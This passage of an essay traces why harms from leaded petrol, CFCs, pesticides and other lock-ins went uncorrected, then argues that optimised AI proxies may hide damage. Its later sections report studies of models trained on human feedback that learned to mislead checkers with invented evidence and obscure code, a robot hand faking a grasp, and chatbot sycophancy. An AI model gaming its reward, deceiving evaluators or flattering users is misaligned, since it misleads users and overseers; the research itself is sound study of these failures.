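Better evidence came from Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, and his colleagues (1979). They collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston because teeth, unlike blood, preserve a record of past exposure. They then compared 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. None of the children had obvious symptoms, but the high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests after adjustment for family background. Using a national survey, Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983) found that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following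 the fall in lead used in petrol. The EPA cut the permitted lead content by about 90% between mid-1985 and January 1986, after its economists estimated that the benefits would be several times the cost to refiners. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

Other countries took longer. In 2002, the UN Environment Programme began campaigning to end the remaining sales of leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to use it in cars, stopped in July 2021. Bribery was one cause of the delay. Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

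Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) estimate in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. That is 2.6 points per person, and people born in the late 1960s had lost almost six each. They used blood-lead surveys from 1976 onwards, estimated earlier levels from the amount of lead sold in petrol, and converted each birth cohort's childhood exposure into lost IQ points using published studies. The estimate relies on reconstructed blood-lead levels for years without surveys, and some of the lead in people's blood came from paint and pipes. Even half that total would be a very large loss, but no individual could have noticed their own share.

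### Where the years went

The table divides both histories into stages. Each boundary takes some judgement, since scientists rarely reach agreement on a particular day.

| Stage | CFCs | Leaded petrol in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | about 47 years, from 1931 to the late 1970s | short, probably a few years at most |
| Detection | about 7 years, to 1985 | about 42 years from first sale, to 1965, including latency |
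| Attribution | about 3 years, to 1988 | about 18 years, to 1983 |
| Response | about 1 year, to the treaty's entry into force in 1989 | about 13 years, to 1996 |
| Total | about 58 years | about 73 years |

The ozone total is therefore 58 years when counted from the start of commercial use, as the definition of the visibility delay requires. The figure of 13 years covers only the period from Molina and Rowland's paper to the treaty's adoption in 1987. With the starting share and threshold used earlier, replacing 13 years with 58 lowers the largest growth advantage that leaves time for correction from about 0.23 to 0.05. CFC use was small before the 1950s, so counting from 1950 may be fairer. That gives a total of 39 years and a limit of about 0.075.

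Most of the ozone delay was latency, the time before damage appeared, which regulators could not have shortened through closer monitoring. Once the damage appeared, the remaining stages took about a decade, because chemists already had a theory to test and observers had decades of readings to compare. Lead began causing damage almost at once, and the delay came from detection and argument. Better monitoring in 1930 could have protected a generation of children, but the company with the most to lose controlled most of the research.

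Governments also began to act before the causes were fully established. The spray-can ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and the EPA first limited lead before Needleman's study. The totals therefore make governments look more passive than they were in both cases.

Leaded petrol also poses a problem for the model because its use became nearly universal but could still be reversed. *The Secret History of Lead* (Kitman, 2000) reports that about 90% of American petrol contained the additive by 1936. A rule that declared lock-in once the cautious share fell to 10% would have wrongly declared it that year. Refiners knew other ways to make high-octane fuel at a modest extra cost, and one large company sold unleaded premium petrol for decades. Cars also wear out, so most of the fleet was replaced within about fifteen years of the change to new cars. Near-universal use makes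 a harmful practice hard to reverse only when the alternatives have gone or become very expensive.

### Was Montreal an easy problem?

People who hope for an agreement on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol. A commenter on a 2024 post by Tom Dlal made the standard objection, that ozone depletion was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, few plants made the chemicals, and substitutes were easy to adopt. Someone replied that solving it still required a joint decision and international cooperation, and that AI is concentrated too, with only a handful of leading laboratories.

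The economics support the objection. According to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American government estimated at the time that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained more than $1.3 trillion. A country in that position doesn't need to trust its rivals before it acts, whereas in Christiano's story, states that restrain AI alone fall behind.

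The objection overstates how ready the substitutes were. Propellants for spray cans were easy to replace, but the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators did not reach commercial production until after the treaty. DuPont had known of candidates in the 1970s but neglected them while it saw no market. The expectation of a binding rule created that market. The problem looks easier now than it did to the negotiators, who disagreed about the science until the end. European producers in particular had resisted deep cuts.

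The reply is right that the Montreal Protocol required governments to make a binding agreement under uncertainty, which shows that they sometimes act before the proof is complete. It doesn't show that they will act when restraint puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. Differences between the two concentrated industries also weaken the comparison. A CFC plant is large enough for inspectors to find and has to keep producing, while a developer can publish an AI model once and thousands of others can then copy it. Refrigerators using the new chemical still kept food cold, but a pause in AI development, which the commenter thinks would be fairly easy to arrange for a short time, offers users no equivalent replacement.

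The physical signal matters at least as much. CFCs have no significant natural source, so finding them in the air showed that industry had released them. Selling more CFCs also didn't make ozone readings look healthier, whereas an AI system can distort the measures used to judge it. Leaded petrol is closer to the AI case because Kehoe's baseline for natural lead levels was itself contaminated. Comparisons between lead and AI often omit that experts warned of the danger before leaded petrol was widespread, so early warnings alone did not bring early action. They also often omit that the phase-out gained a powerful commercial ally by chance, when carmakers needed unleaded petrol for catalytic converters, which were meant to reduce other pollutants. Efforts to limit harm from AI may gain a similar ally, for instance if insurers or large customers need systems whose results they can verify, but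 nobody can control when that happens.

### How typical are these delays?

The European Environment Agency collected fourteen similar case studies in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covering subjects such as asbestos, benzene, X-rays, overfishing and mad cow disease. Farman wrote the chapter on ozone. The editors asked each author to identify the first credible warning, what people did or failed to do about it, and what followed. A second volume in 2013 added about twenty more case studies, including one on leaded petrol.

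The response to lead was slow, but not exceptionally so for this collection. A British factory inspector described the damage from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. Doctors reported benzene poisoning in 1897, but American regulators did not attempt a strict limit until the late 1970s. Some responses were quicker. Oyster harvests in Arcachon Bay in France failed in the late 1970s, and researchers traced the failure to tributyltin, a chemical in boat paint. France banned the paint on small boats in 1982. The damage was confined to particular bays, the oysters had visibly deformed shells, and growers whose livelihoods depended on the oysters were watching them.

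These cases can't be used to estimate an average delay, because the editors did not select them at random. The agency wanted lessons about precaution, and the editors chose hazards whose harm was by then well established, which left out false alarms. For the first volume, they invited critics to contribute examples of needless regulation but received none they could use. For the second, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. Most of the others were real risks or remained in dispute, so the count depends on how much evidence is required to call a warning false.

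The selection also distorts the delays in both directions. Companies and regulators sometimes catch a harm in testing and withdraw the product before anyone writes its history, so the collection has too few short delays. It also omits harms that nobody has yet traced to a cause, and those delays are still growing.

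## When has competition entrenched a harmful practice first?

The United States could give up leaded petrol even after leaded petrol had taken most of the market, partly because a car running on unleaded worked just as well when most other cars used leaded. Some practices are harder to leave because each new user makes them more attractive to the next, or makes the alternative less workable. Such a practice can become entrenched before anyone learns of the harm it does, and stay entrenched afterwards.

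### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how competition can lock in a technology. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses the technology that has the higher payoff for them at that moment and keeps it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But a technology's payoff also rises with the number of people who already have it, because makers learn from experience and users gain from being compatible with each other. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*.

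*Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Puffert, adapts a numerical example from Arthur. When neither technology has any users, a buyer who likes A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, while a buyer who likes B gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Suppose 50 people have taken A and 45 have taken B. The next buyer who likes B would get 13 from A and 14.5 from B, so they take B. But if A has 80 users and B has 55, the same buyer would get 16 from A and 15.5 from B, so they take A despite liking B. Buyers who like A take it too, so A's lead can only grow from then on.

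In general, let g be the amount by which a buyer prefers B at the start, and r the amount that each earlier adopter adds. That buyer switches to A once

(users of A) − (users of B) > g/r

With g = 2 and r = 0.1, a technology is locked in once it leads by more than 20 users. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk that moves up or down by one with each new buyer. From an even start, lock-in takes about 400 buyers on average. If A starts ten users ahead, it has about a three in four chance of winning. Doubling r halves the lead needed and cuts the average wait to about a quarter, because a random walk takes roughly four times as many steps to get twice as far.

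An earlier version of the paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes an island where cars arrive before any rule of the road. Drivers start out on both sides, one side gets ahead by chance, and eventually everyone joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and small rewards for individual drivers won't reverse the result. In the paper's numerical example, once technology A leads technology B by 100 users, even a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose it, and the subsidy needed rises with every new user of A.

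Here neither technology is better at first, and the winner's advantage comes from having won. In the earlier calculation of how long cautious firms last, by contrast, proxy-optimising firms had a constant growth advantage from the start.

Arthur also considered a case where the worse option wins. All buyers are alike. A is worth 10 to its first user and 0.1 more to each later one, while B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. Yet B would have been worth more than A after 30 adoptions. The hundredth buyer gets about 20 from A, but would have got almost 34 from B if everyone had chosen B instead. Lock-in begins with the first buyer, and the loss is invisible because nobody has used B enough to find out how good it could have been.

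### If lock-in is so costly, why doesn't someone fix it?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that Arthur's numbers leave out what people know and what they can own. Suppose a company owns the rights to B and knows how its payoff will rise. It could pay the first buyer 6 to choose B, the next slightly less, and so on until B matched A without a subsidy after 20 buyers. The subsidies would total 63, but B is worth about 390 more than A over the first hundred buyers, so the company could recover its money by charging more later. An inferior technology should therefore survive only if nobody knows of a better one, or if switching costs more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count either case as a market failure, a term they reserve for remediable errors, in which people could have known about a better path and feasibly taken it but didn't.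 They say that nobody has documented a convincing example of such an error.

Much of the evidence concerns typewriters and video recorders. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, and that it then shut out the faster Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Puffert reports another specialist's estimate of about 10% and points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing schools. But even a 10% advantage might not repay the cost of retraining.

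Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS launched there in 1977 and overtook Betamax within months, mainly because its tapes recorded for longer. By 1983, Betamax had fallen to 12% of the world market. The common belief that Betamax gave a better picture has little support in the tests that Liebowitz and Margolis cite. Puffert describes other research showing that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Increasing returns therefore affected the contest, but they didn't protect the format that came first.

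Britain's coal wagons are better evidence that an inefficient practice can become locked in. Railways there kept using small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked them in 1915. Research that Puffert summarises estimates that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and returned 24% a year to society. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the ownership rules sooner would have been expensive. Puffert concedes that this might keep the case out of their category of avoidable inefficiency, but he thinks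 a category that excludes it is too narrow to be very useful.

Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that businesses correct many of the errors that occur in Arthur's model, particularly in consumer products that somebody owns. Such correction works less well when nobody can own the better practice or when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A cautious firm, for example, can't patent restraint and charge its rivals for using it. Arthur also found that buyers' ability to anticipate what others will choose may strengthen the tendency to lock in, because people join the technology they expect to win.

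### Pesticides

Ignorance does little to explain why chemical pest control is hard to abandon. In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) asked why it remained dominant despite many claims that its main competitor, integrated pest management, was better. Integrated pest management relies on pests' natural enemies and on methods such as crop rotation, and farmers spray only when the expected damage would cost more than treatment. Kogan (1998), in *Integrated Pest Management*, traces the approach to the late 1800s, so it is older than modern insecticides.

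Integrated control may fail for a farmer who adopts it alone, because insecticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and kills the predatory insects, and the surviving predators wander off to other farms. Suppose that spraying earns a farmer 100 a season, while integrated control earns 70 if all the neighbours spray and 120 if none do. If earnings from integrated control rise steadily as more neighbours stop spraying, switching pays only once more than 60% of them have stopped. Every farmer would earn 20 more a season if they all switched together, but the first to switch would lose 30.

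Companies also find it hard to make money by correcting this. Once a predator is established, it keeps eating pests at no further cost and spreads to farms that never paid for it, while a pesticide company can sell its product every season. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, applied Cowan and Gunby's argument to tomato growing in Ghana. They cite an estimate that research spending on chemical control had been about five times that on biological control. Integrated control needs a lot of research because researchers have to adapt it to each crop and region.

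Much of the harm from pesticides was visible early. Houseflies resistant to DDT appeared within about two years of its general sale in 1945. During the 1950s, entomologists saw pests come back in greater numbers after spraying had killed their predators. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought the problem to the public in 1962, but American farmers' use of pesticides kept growing until about 1980. In 1996, the US National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* still listed resistance and pest outbreaks caused by spraying among the reasons to doubt that reliance on pesticides could last.

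How much farmers lost overall is less clear. Insecticides also protected harvests and saved labour, and Wolff and Recke assume that integrated control is better for society without showing it. The evidence that farmers found it hard to switch to integrated control is stronger than the evidence that switching would have made them all richer.

Some farmers did reduce their reliance on insecticides. Puffert notes that resistance and the arrival of new pests have sometimes upset a local lock-in. In the 1990s, Australian cotton growers were spraying more and more as bollworms became resistant. The Guardian's *‘Leave it to nature’* (2025) describes how attracting predatory insects helped them cut back, though cotton genetically modified to make its own insecticide also contributed a great deal. In 1986, Indonesia banned 57 insecticides for use on rice, after spraying had killed the spiders and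 other predators that controlled a pest called the brown planthopper. The ban applied to all rice farmers at once, so none had to cut back before their neighbours did. Spraying rose again in the 2000s after official support for reducing it faded.

### Farming and health

Clarke gives a much older example, suggesting that farming made people less healthy but allowed their communities to grow. Farmers then outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations the farmers could not return to foraging. Archaeologists broadly accept that farmers displaced foragers in many places, but still debate whether farming made people less healthy.

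The argument that farming harmed health rests largely on skeletons. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from before and after the adoption of farming, and most of these found more signs of infection and poor nutrition among farmers. James Wood and colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that such evidence is hard to interpret. A disease has to last for some time before it marks the bones, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years, while frailer people died before their bones were affected. Skeletons from a healthier population could therefore show more signs of disease.

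Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) instead compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were almost 4 cm shorter than earlier foragers. This suggests poorer nutrition or more disease in childhood, although the difference shrank once the researchers allowed for ancestry.

Samuel Bowles, the economist whom Clarke cites, estimated in 2011 how many calories early farmers and foragers obtained per hour of work and found no sign that farmers did better. He proposed that farming spread because it supported larger populations and stronger armies, rather than because it made food easier to get. Ancient DNA fits this explanation in Europe, where people descended from Anatolian farmers largely replaced the local foragers.

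In central Europe, farmers and foragers lived near each other for about two thousand years, so there was a comparison group that might have revealed the damage in time. But nobody was keeping records of health over several generations, and what people could see would have favoured farming, since farming villages were larger and had more children. Even recognising the damage might not have helped. If a piece of land can feed ten farmers but only one forager, nine out of ten people would have to leave or starve before the rest could return to foraging.

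Where there were fewer people, some partly returned to foraging. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller (2012) argue that people in much of Britain largely gave up growing cereals after about 3300 BC and relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts for more than a thousand years. Lock-in was therefore slow and incomplete in some regions. Farming probably became locked in before anyone could recognise the harm, but the size of that harm remains uncertain.

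### Muskets and land in New Zealand

Another of Clarke's precedents is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes had fought each other long before Europeans arrived, but in the early nineteenth century some northern tribes began to buy muskets from traders. Hongi Hika, a leader of the Ngāpuhi, came back from a trip to England and Sydney in 1821 with several hundred muskets and led raids on tribes that had few or none. Those tribes then had to arm too, so they grew potatoes and prepared flax fibre to trade for guns. Estimates of the deaths in these Musket Wars run as high as 20,000, out of a population of perhaps 100,000, though both numbers are rough.

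This harm and its cause were obvious without research. But if one tribe alone had given up its muskets, it would have been at the mercy of the others, and no authority could disarm them all. Historians disagree about how far muskets caused the wars. Angela Ballara argues in *Taua* (2003) that the fighting grew out of customary duties to avenge wrongs and would have happened in some form without muskets. The fighting died down in the 1830s, partly because most tribes had muskets by then and could no longer expect easy victories.

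Clarke treats the loss of land as part of the same process, in which tribes sold land for guns and tools. The dates fit this poorly, because Māori lost most of their land after 1840, when the race for muskets was largely over. In 1840, about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, while the Māori text gave it a more limited right to govern and left the chiefs their authority over their lands. The treaty also gave the Crown first claim on any land for sale, which the Crown used to keep out other buyers and pay very little. In 1848, according to Clarke, it bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

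Some chiefs at Waitangi had spoken against the treaty and warned that they would lose land and standing. By 1858, settlers outnumbered Māori. That year, tribes in the central North Island installed a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, partly so that they could refuse as a group to sell land. Elsewhere, a single willing seller could still make a tribe lose land it wanted to keep. At Waitara, on the west coast, the government accepted a minor chief's offer of land over the objections of a more senior chief, and war broke out in 1860. British troops invaded the king's territory in 1863, and the government later confiscated about 1.2 million acres there.

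Correcting a harm in time requires people to recognise the danger and act together. The king's supporters did both, but only eighteen years after the treaty, when the settlers already had enough people and an army to take the land by force. Clarke considers this a fairly close analogy to Christiano's story of drifting proxies, but it is looser than that because the settlers had wanted land from the start. They more closely resemble an influence-seeking system with its own aims than a measure that slowly stops tracking its goal.

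### When people know and still can't stop

In New Zealand and on many farms, knowing about the harm was not enough to stop it, because those who acted on that knowledge first put themselves at a disadvantage to their rivals. Fossil fuels are a current example on a far larger scale. Scientists had agreed by the 1990s that emissions were warming the climate, yet companies went on building coal plants that can run for more than 50 years.

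*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis et al., 2016) reports that every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity commits the world to roughly a billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide. It cites estimates that replacing a coal plant early could require a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne, and replacing petrol and diesel cars more than $1,000. Clean alternatives have since become cheaper, so those prices are probably too high. But each new plant still gives its owners and suppliers a reason to oppose change, and correction can keep getting more expensive while the response is delayed.

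Knowing about a harm can't shorten that delay much if whoever stops first loses out. Some economists regard social media as a similar trap, which many users would leave only if others left too. British railways got rid of the old coal wagons, and Indonesian rice farmers cut their spraying, after a government changed the rules for everyone involved. The Māori king could not change the rules for the settlers, and no government can change them for every country that burns coal.

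## Why might damage from optimised proxies stay hidden?

Everyone could see what muskets did, and most people now accept what burning coal does, but it was hard to get rivals to stop together. Proxy drift could prevent correction before rivals try to coordinate, because people won't act on damage that they haven't noticed or that they blame on something else. Several mechanisms could lengthen the visibility delay for AI systems, some supported by experiments and others only plausible so far.

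### The indicators are the target

The figures that would normally reveal a problem look healthy as long as the system keeps improving them, as with the tutoring software's test scores. Optimising a proxy also tends to push the damage towards whatever nobody measures. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem to this effect by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020). In their model, the world has several valuable features, improving any of them uses limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. As optimisation approaches the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, moving resources from it to a feature that counts would raise the score further.

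Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Their true value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total of 6. If beauty is hard to measure and people maximise happiness alone, happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to 0. Happiness has risen by 42%, but the total has fallen by 29%. If both had started at 2, the total would have risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25. So the theorem identifies where losses will occur, but it doesn't prove that they outweigh the gains or show how soon they will arrive.

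American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, ranking them by predicted medical costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the records of almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm ranked them as healthier than they were. Among patients who scored high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Closing the gap would have raised the Black share of this group from about 18% to 47%.

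The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked it against costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer's team found the error because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which measured health more directly. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The problem was easy to fix once found, but outside researchers rarely get to see a commercial algorithm's scores alongside such detailed records.

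### Training on approval

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that this hides faults. Engineers normally make a product safe by trying a design and fixing what goes wrong, which works only if they can see the faults.

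Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write software that fails without reporting an error. Customers still run into the same faults, and over time into more of them, because nobody fixes faults that don't appear on the dashboard. Feedback training similarly removes faults that raters notice, but it also rewards anything that hides faults from them. In one case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. A system doesn't need to be advanced or deceitful to learn this kind of behaviour, because people have systematic blind spots and training favours behaviour whose faults they miss.

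Raters also can't penalise a danger they haven't thought of. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans, but never asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Wentworth compares this to leaded petrol, and thinks only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed its harms. The history only partly supports him, because lead did its damage quickly and the industry's control of the research caused much of the delay.

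A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. The commenter argued that feedback training fixes some faults and hides others, so it could make the difference on a problem of middling difficulty if developers don't overuse it. Wentworth replied that companies will in any case fix the faults their customers can see, so extra research on feedback training would matter only in a narrow range of situations. He put the probability that trial and error fails to align human-level AI close to 1. The commenter pointed out that Christiano, whom Wentworth quotes at length, is much less pessimistic.

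People can measure whether training fixes more errors than it hides. Let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and m the share of wrong answers that a human checker accepts. Undetected errors then make up e × m of all answers. If training raises m by half, it has to cut e by a third to keep undetected errors from growing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both quantities for two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could write their own tests. After feedback training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how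 often people accepted wrong output, and how far errors would have had to fall to offset the change. The question-answering model appears twice because the researchers tried two versions of the reward.

| Task | Wrong output accepted, before training | After training | Cut in errors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings on this task | 41% | 65% | 37% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% | 33% |
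| Programming | 30% | 48% | 38% |

The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the checkers' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the first test a checker tried. A detection method that reads a model's internal activity spotted flaws that researchers had planted in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the flaws described here.

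The experiment's design produced part of the programming result, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. When they rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The trouble therefore came from a reward with the same weaknesses as human checking, which is the only kind available when nobody can easily check the truth. Today's models are far more accurate than these two, so e is lower on such tasks, but the experiment can't show whether their remaining errors are easier to catch.

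### When people prefer the harmful version

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against. Models tend towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on more than 11,000 prompts and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

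Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their conduct. Those who talked to the approving version felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that watched only ratings and return visits would conclude that the approving version was the better product.

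Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues reported that people described the chatbot as objective about as often when it approved of them as when it disapproved. In another experiment, participants trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI system, but it swayed them just as much. The study somewhat exaggerates the effect of sycophancy, because it compared the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to find fault rather than with a neutral one. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, and many may have apologised later anyway.

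Everyday use provides similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. The study used an automated tool to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At a rate not far below one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases daily.

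In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some users who sent personal messages written by the AI regretted it afterwards, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users give the rating during the conversation, so it can't reflect any regret that comes later.

The share of risky conversations in this feedback appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. They also measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The evidence that harm is growing is therefore weaker than the evidence, from the high ratings, that user approval is a poor warning of harm.

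### Thin damage needs large samples

Even an honest measure can miss damage that is small for each person. Statisticians often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a loss of 1.5 points is d = 0.1. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. These requirements contribute the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 to the formula for how many people each group needs:

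n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

| Effect (d) | Equivalent in IQ points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 40,000 |

Needleman's study of lead compared groups of 58 and 100 children and found a gap of about 4.5 IQ points, or d = 0.3. A rule of thumb for sample size calls for roughly 180 children in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably. By the same rule, a study as small as Needleman's would miss the gap slightly more often than it found it.

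Modern experiments on AI are larger but still can't detect very small effects. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues set a target of 800 participants for the live-chat experiment, to detect effects of d = 0.1 or more. But with 400 people in each group, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.2, and the chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 is only about 30%. This doesn't undermine their findings, because the reported effects were larger, at roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to make amends, judging by the confidence intervals. But the experiment would probably have missed a subtler harm.

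Slow damage becomes easier to detect as it builds up. Suppose a system lowers some ability by 0.02 standard deviations for each year of use, compared with people who don't use it. A study with 40,000 people in each group could detect the loss after one year, while one with 1,600 would need five years and one with 400 would need ten. If g is the yearly loss, the wait is about

t ≈ 4/(g√n)

Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the wait. That wait is one of the few parts of the visibility delay that money can directly shorten, provided somebody starts measuring the right ability early.

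Larger samples only reduce errors due to chance. If people who choose to use the system already differ from everyone else by 0.05 standard deviations, that difference could hide an effect of 0.02 or be mistaken for one, however many people take part. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to use the system or go without it. But that requires enough people who can still go without it, and they become scarce as the system spreads.

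Suppose researchers draw a random sample from a population in which a share p uses the system. The total number of people they need is about

N ≈ 8/[p(1 − p)d²]

Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes a sample of 3,200 people if half the population uses the system, about 81,000 if 99% does and about 800,000 if 99.9% does. If everybody uses it, no sample is large enough. Researchers can save effort by seeking out non-users, but they would still need at least 800 of them, and people who avoid a system that 99% of others use are unlikely to be typical.

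Non-users may also suffer some of the damage. A pupil who never uses the tutoring software may still have teachers who adapted their lessons to it. If the software harms users and non-users equally, a comparison between them will show no effect. Comparing people with those from earlier years avoids this problem, but it requires records from before the system spread, like the ozone readings from Halley, and many other things will have changed. A company could also keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version.

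### Fewer medium-sized warnings

People may learn less about serious faults because they are good at repairing minor ones. Christiano thinks governments may be unable to agree on an expensive response to influence-seeking systems until something has clearly gone wrong. If people keep fixing failures while they are small, he thinks there may never be a medium-sized one to persuade governments to act.

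The same could happen with ordinary faults in systems that optimise only for their proxy. Suppose an automated lending system has 90 faults that each have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in any year, and ten that each have a 2% chance. Staff permanently fix each fault the first time it causes an incident. They can expect about 45 incidents in the first year but only 0.2 in the eleventh, or one every five years. By then they will have fixed nearly all the common faults but only about two of the ten rare ones. If the rare faults are also the most damaging, the low incident rate will be a poor guide to the remaining danger.

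The repairs are still worth making, since most of the faults have gone. But if the bank responds to the good record by giving the system more loans to decide and dismissing the staff who used to check them, a rare remaining fault will do more damage when it appears. Airlines reduce a similar risk by collecting reports of near misses, so they can learn about a fault before it causes a crash. AI developers could do the same, but only for failures that someone recognises as near misses. Proxy drift may produce few of these, because the system appears to be doing well.

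### The case for early visibility

George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. It finds the best solution to problems with many constraints, such as how to meet a set of nutritional needs. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), he recalled using it to plan his own diet and telling his wife to serve whatever the computer produced. As a proxy for feeling full, he maximised the weight of his food, not counting water. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, the next solution included 200 stock cubes a day, and after several more attempts he gave up.

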